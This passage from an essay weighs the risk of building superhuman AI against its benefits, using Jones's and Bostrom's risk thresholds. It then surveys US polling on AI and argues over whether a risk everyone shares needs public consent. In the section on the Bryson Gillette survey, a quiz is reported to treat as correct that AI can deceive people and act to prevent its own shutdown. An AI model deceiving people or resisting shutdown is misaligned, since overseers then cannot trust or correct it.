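People would survive some AI disasters, such as a spread of authoritarian rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Neither Jones nor Bostrom assigns a lower value to a long life if it is lived under a dictatorship.

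### Which estimates change the verdict

The next table compares three estimates with the limits above, for a choice between building superhuman AI now and never building it. The discounted Bostrom row uses the 3% rate.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | If the risk is 5% | If it is 25% | If it is 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, faster growth, risk aversion 3 | 1.9% | Don't build | Don't build | Don't build |
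| Jones, faster growth, risk aversion 2 | 4.9% | Don't build, narrowly | Don't build | Don't build |
| Jones, the same with half the death rate | 29% | Build | Build | Don't build |
| Bostrom, 20 extra years of life | 33% | Build | Build | Don't build |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years, with a discount | 44% | Build | Build | Don't build |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years, no discount | 97% | Build | Build | Build |

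If the risk is below about 2%, building is the better choice in every row. Between 5% and 25%, where many of the experts' estimates lie, the answer depends almost entirely on whether superhuman AI would lengthen life in a way that nothing safer could. Someone who expects centuries of extra life should accept a risk of either 5% or 25%, while someone who expects only more wealth should refuse both, unless she thinks extra money hardly loses its value as people get richer.

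The option of waiting makes the second group more cautious. In Bostrom's simplest model, a starting risk of 25% justifies a delay of nearly three years whether safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year or half of it. At a starting risk of 5%, the best delay is seven months if research removes half the risk each year and zero if it removes a tenth. The best delay therefore depends on the speed of safety research as well as the size of the risk. Bostrom assumes values for that speed because nobody has measured it.

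## What the public wants, and how much it should count

Bostrom's heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, but nobody has asked the public to decide about superhuman AI. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI in general, and most of the answers are unfavourable.

### Too fast for most Americans

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and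 about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half gave high priority to competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for not slowing down.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July does not seem to have changed many minds about the pace of AI. In February, 63% of adults had already told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly. Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose, so the two polls are not strictly comparable. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and had reached 52% by 2023.

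People are less gloomy about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults on 9–13 October. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for themselves and 49% bad. 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 33% that it would cause human extinction. Only 34% saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier, although about half of adults already use chatbots.

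People accept AI more readily when a person can overrule it. In a West Health-Gallup Center survey of 5,330 adults, released in November 2026, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could change them, and 9% if no doctor reviewed them (HealthDay, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, 2026). For X-rays and other scans, about as many were comfortable with AI reading the image if a doctor could overrule it (53%) as with a doctor reading it with some help from AI (52%).

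### A missing middle answer

Pollsters who ask whether AI is good or bad get very different figures, depending on which answers they offer.

| Poll | Asked about | Bad, or more harm | Good, or more good | Equally good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | AI in general | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Oneself over 20 years | 31% | 23% | 27% |
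| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | One's day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | Not offered |
| ABC, October 2026 | Society | 57% | 42% | Not offered |
| ABC, October 2026 | Oneself | 49% | 50% | Not offered |

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), just over half of adults chose "equal amounts of harm and good". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, did not offer that option and asked about respondents' daily lives.

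The public appears both more hostile to AI and more evenly divided when a poll offers no middle answer. Critics outnumber supporters by more than four to one in Gallup's poll, which lets people answer "equal", but by only about 1.4 to one in ABC's, which doesn't. The questions also differ in other ways, but many people who would choose "equal" probably lean towards "good" when they have to pick a side. A campaigner can therefore quote ABC's 57% to show that most people think AI is bad, and a company can quote Gallup's 39% to show that most people don't.

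More people also say they are worried about extinction from AI than say it is likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second survey published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is more than twice the share who told ABC the risk of extinction was high. People can reasonably worry about something they think is unlikely, just as most people who buy fire insurance don't expect a fire.

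Results for small groups need even more care. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 81% of people born from 1997 to 2008 expected AI to reduce job opportunities, a larger share than in any older generation. Two months later, CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults with YouGov and found that only 57% of those under 30, nearly the same age group, expected fewer jobs, a smaller share than in any older group. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers and YouGov questions its sample online, which may explain part of the difference. In Pew's June survey, the figure for adults under 30 was 73%, about the same as for people aged 30 to 64.

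### Slowing down or stopping

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac's September survey offered four options for what American companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down, the most common answer, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. 86% of respondents also supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development.

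In an earlier survey for the Future of Life Institute, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. This result and Quinnipiac's can both be accurate, because people in the earlier survey could support several approaches, whereas Quinnipiac asked for the one closest to their view. If 30% of people prefer to stop, and three-quarters of the 47% who prefer to slow down would also accept a pause, then about 65% support a pause. Neither survey shows that most people would choose a pause over a slower pace.

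The questions also include little about what people would give up. Supporting a delay is easy when the pollster mentions only safety. A respondent whose father has Alzheimer's disease might answer differently if told that a two-year pause could delay a treatment by two years, or that the father might never get one under a ban.

### What people say about superhuman AI

The polls discussed so far asked about AI in general, and many respondents were probably thinking of the chatbot on their phone. The most detailed survey about superhuman AI is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute published the results.

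Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI close to Bostrom's definition. It said supporters expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". They then rated reasons for and against developing it, and most found reasons on both sides convincing. For example, 67% thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

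Finally, respondents said how companies should proceed. The main result, that 64% were "not bought in", combines the 30% who wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI and the 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Another 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

The 64% figure helps the institute's campaign for a prohibition. The survey supports the conditional ban in the Statement on Superintelligence, but it does not show that most people want a permanent one. Amodei, who says Anthropic would stop if nobody could build AI safely, could agree with the 34% and still disagree with the institute about what counts as confirmation that AI is safe.

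Bryson Gillette also reports that people who know more about AI are more cautious. Of those who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% were not bought in, compared with 49% of those who scored low. But the quiz included questions on whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and the correct answer to both was yes, so people who already worried about AI would tend to score well. People who described their own knowledge as advanced were more open to unrestricted development, but many of them work in technology.

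Among people who work on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both, even though the two policies conflict. People often agree with whatever a pollster proposes when they don't have to choose between proposals.

Pollsters can avoid this problem with paired statements, in which respondents choose which of two opposing views is closer to their own. The institute used them in its February 2026 poll, which found large majorities for human oversight. The weakness of this format is that the sponsor writes both statements. In an invented example, "People should stay in charge of AI" would easily beat "Companies should do as they like", but might not beat "Doctors should get better AI as soon as it passes its safety tests".

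### Why people use what they distrust

The simplest explanation is that AI helps its users and harms other people. A job applicant gets a better letter, while the harm falls on a translator or the neighbours of a data centre. ABC's results are consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because if 50% say AI is good for them and 57% say it is bad for society, as few as 7% may believe both.

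People are also generally more optimistic about themselves than about the country. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people worried it would make their own job obsolete. Many could be right about both, since AI could eliminate some jobs but not most. Still, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, so they did not think the harm would fall only on others.

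iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the October poll, describes a 33-year-old mother of two in Missouri who found AI very useful in a legal dispute about housing. But she had also mistaken AI videos for real ones and felt deceived, and she doesn't want her children to use AI as a substitute for contact with people.

Some people may also use AI to keep up with others, even though they would prefer that nobody used it. This would help explain why young adults, who use chatbots most, have soured on AI so quickly. Gallup found that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 27% in 2024. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect, because none of these polls asked people whether they would prefer everyone to go without AI.

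The evidence is most direct for distrust of the companies. In the May poll by CBS News, 78% said AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share said they were trying to give themselves more power. But 71% also said the companies wanted to advance science and medicine, and 68% said they wanted to make tasks easier. At least 46% must therefore believe that companies want both to make tasks easier and to replace workers. In Quinnipiac's March survey, only 5% thought the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% thought they did not and 46% did not know enough to say. People can still use the products of companies they distrust, as many do with banks.

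Some of the disapproval comes from people who hardly use AI, but not all of it. Even among those who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI, 54% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 40% expected more good. Income made a larger difference. People in households earning over $200,000 expected more good than harm, by 52% to 41%, while those in households earning under $50,000 expected more harm, by 60% to 26%. This may reflect who benefits from AI now, or who has savings to fall back on if things go badly.

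### Whether a shared risk needs shared agreement

Majority disapproval would matter less if people could simply stay away from AI. Nobody can opt out of the consequences of superhuman AI, and that is the basis of the argument from consent:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious danger without their agreement, unless there is a special justification.
2. A company that built superhuman AI would expose everyone to such a danger, including people who never used its products.
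3. Nobody can ask eight billion people one by one, so the closest substitute is a public decision in which everyone has a say.
4. So companies should not build superhuman AI until the public has agreed.

The first premise needs an exception, because otherwise nobody could drive a car. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), suggests that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from a society with cars and ambulances, and the law holds careless drivers responsible. Developers could argue that AI is similar because everyone would share in the cures. That defence depends on everyone getting the cures, which developers have not guaranteed, and on people being able to hold someone responsible afterwards, which would be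 impossible if everyone died.

Developers might also say that people have already agreed by using chatbots. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the philosopher David Hume rejected a similar argument about governments. He compared it to saying that a man accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Chatbot users are freer, since they can close the app, but that would not protect them from a superhuman system. So using a chatbot can't count as accepting the danger.

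The third premise also has a problem, because if 60% vote for a gamble that might kill everyone, the other 40% have still not consented. People usually accept losing a vote because they may win the next one and reverse the decision, but after a catastrophe there might be no next vote. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority, as many countries do for changes to their constitutions. The Statement demands "strong public buy-in", which also suggests a higher threshold, but it gives no figure.

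Public agreement does not have to come through a referendum. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were scientific organisations and government regulators, while the companies building it came fourth.

### If opinion is shallow

The most obvious objection is that people do not know enough about AI for their opinions to count. Poll answers that contradict each other or change with the wording of the question support this objection, as do shifts in opinion among party supporters. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2026, the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans accounted for most of the change. They may have followed politicians, since a Republican president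 was promoting AI by then.

Other opinions have been more stable. Overall concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, and people in both parties give high priority to human control. Polls are therefore better evidence of a general wish for caution than of support for a particular law.

The 33% of the public who see a high risk of extinction have no special knowledge of it, so their answer is almost no evidence of the actual risk. But experts have no special authority over how much danger people should accept in exchange for wealth or a longer life, and the acceptable level of risk in Jones's and Bostrom's calculations depends heavily on how people make that trade-off.

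The public's ignorance about AI is also a strange reason to go ahead without asking people. When a patient doesn't understand an operation, the surgeon has to explain it before operating. Governments can do something similar by bringing together a random sample of citizens, giving them time to question experts from both sides, and asking for a recommendation. Ireland used a citizens' assembly of this kind before its 2018 referendum on abortion. A ten-minute survey can't replace that process, but consistent opposition in surveys is a good reason to begin it.

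### Technologies that people did vote on

Nobody voted on electricity, the car or the internet, and few people now wish a majority could have blocked them. But people could regulate these inventions after seeing their effects. Cars, for example, spread for decades before most countries required seat belts. If the public waited to see the effects of a superhuman AI system, it might lose the power to respond.

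Voters have sometimes decided whether to use a technology before it went into operation. In 1978, 50.5% of voters in Austria rejected a nuclear power station that the country had already built at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Austria later built a coal-fired station nearby, although coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. The public's right to choose does not ensure a good choice, and this one may well have led to more deaths.

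A case from Cambridge, Massachusetts, is more encouraging. In 1976 the city council halted some genetic engineering experiments at local universities and asked a panel of residents to study them. After several months the panel recommended going ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The delay was short, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. But the experiments were much less dangerous than many people had feared, and scientists already knew how to contain them, whereas nobody yet has a proven way to contain superhuman AI.

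### Voters in other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), found that half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 34% in the median country and 16% in South Korea. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, reported in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, but only 39% of Americans and 36% of people in the Netherlands agreed. Ipsos's online samples in some poorer countries consist mostly of educated city dwellers, so they may exaggerate enthusiasm there. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and neither asked about superhuman AI.

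An American majority therefore can't speak for the world. A ban that suited Americans could deny Indonesians cures for which they would have accepted some risk. But the same objection applies to an American company that goes ahead with superhuman AI, since Indonesians haven't agreed to the danger either. The two cases differ somewhat, because people don't usually have the right to endanger their neighbours to get a treatment they want. In practice, governments would have to agree on behalf of their people, and some of those governments, including China's, don't have to win free elections.
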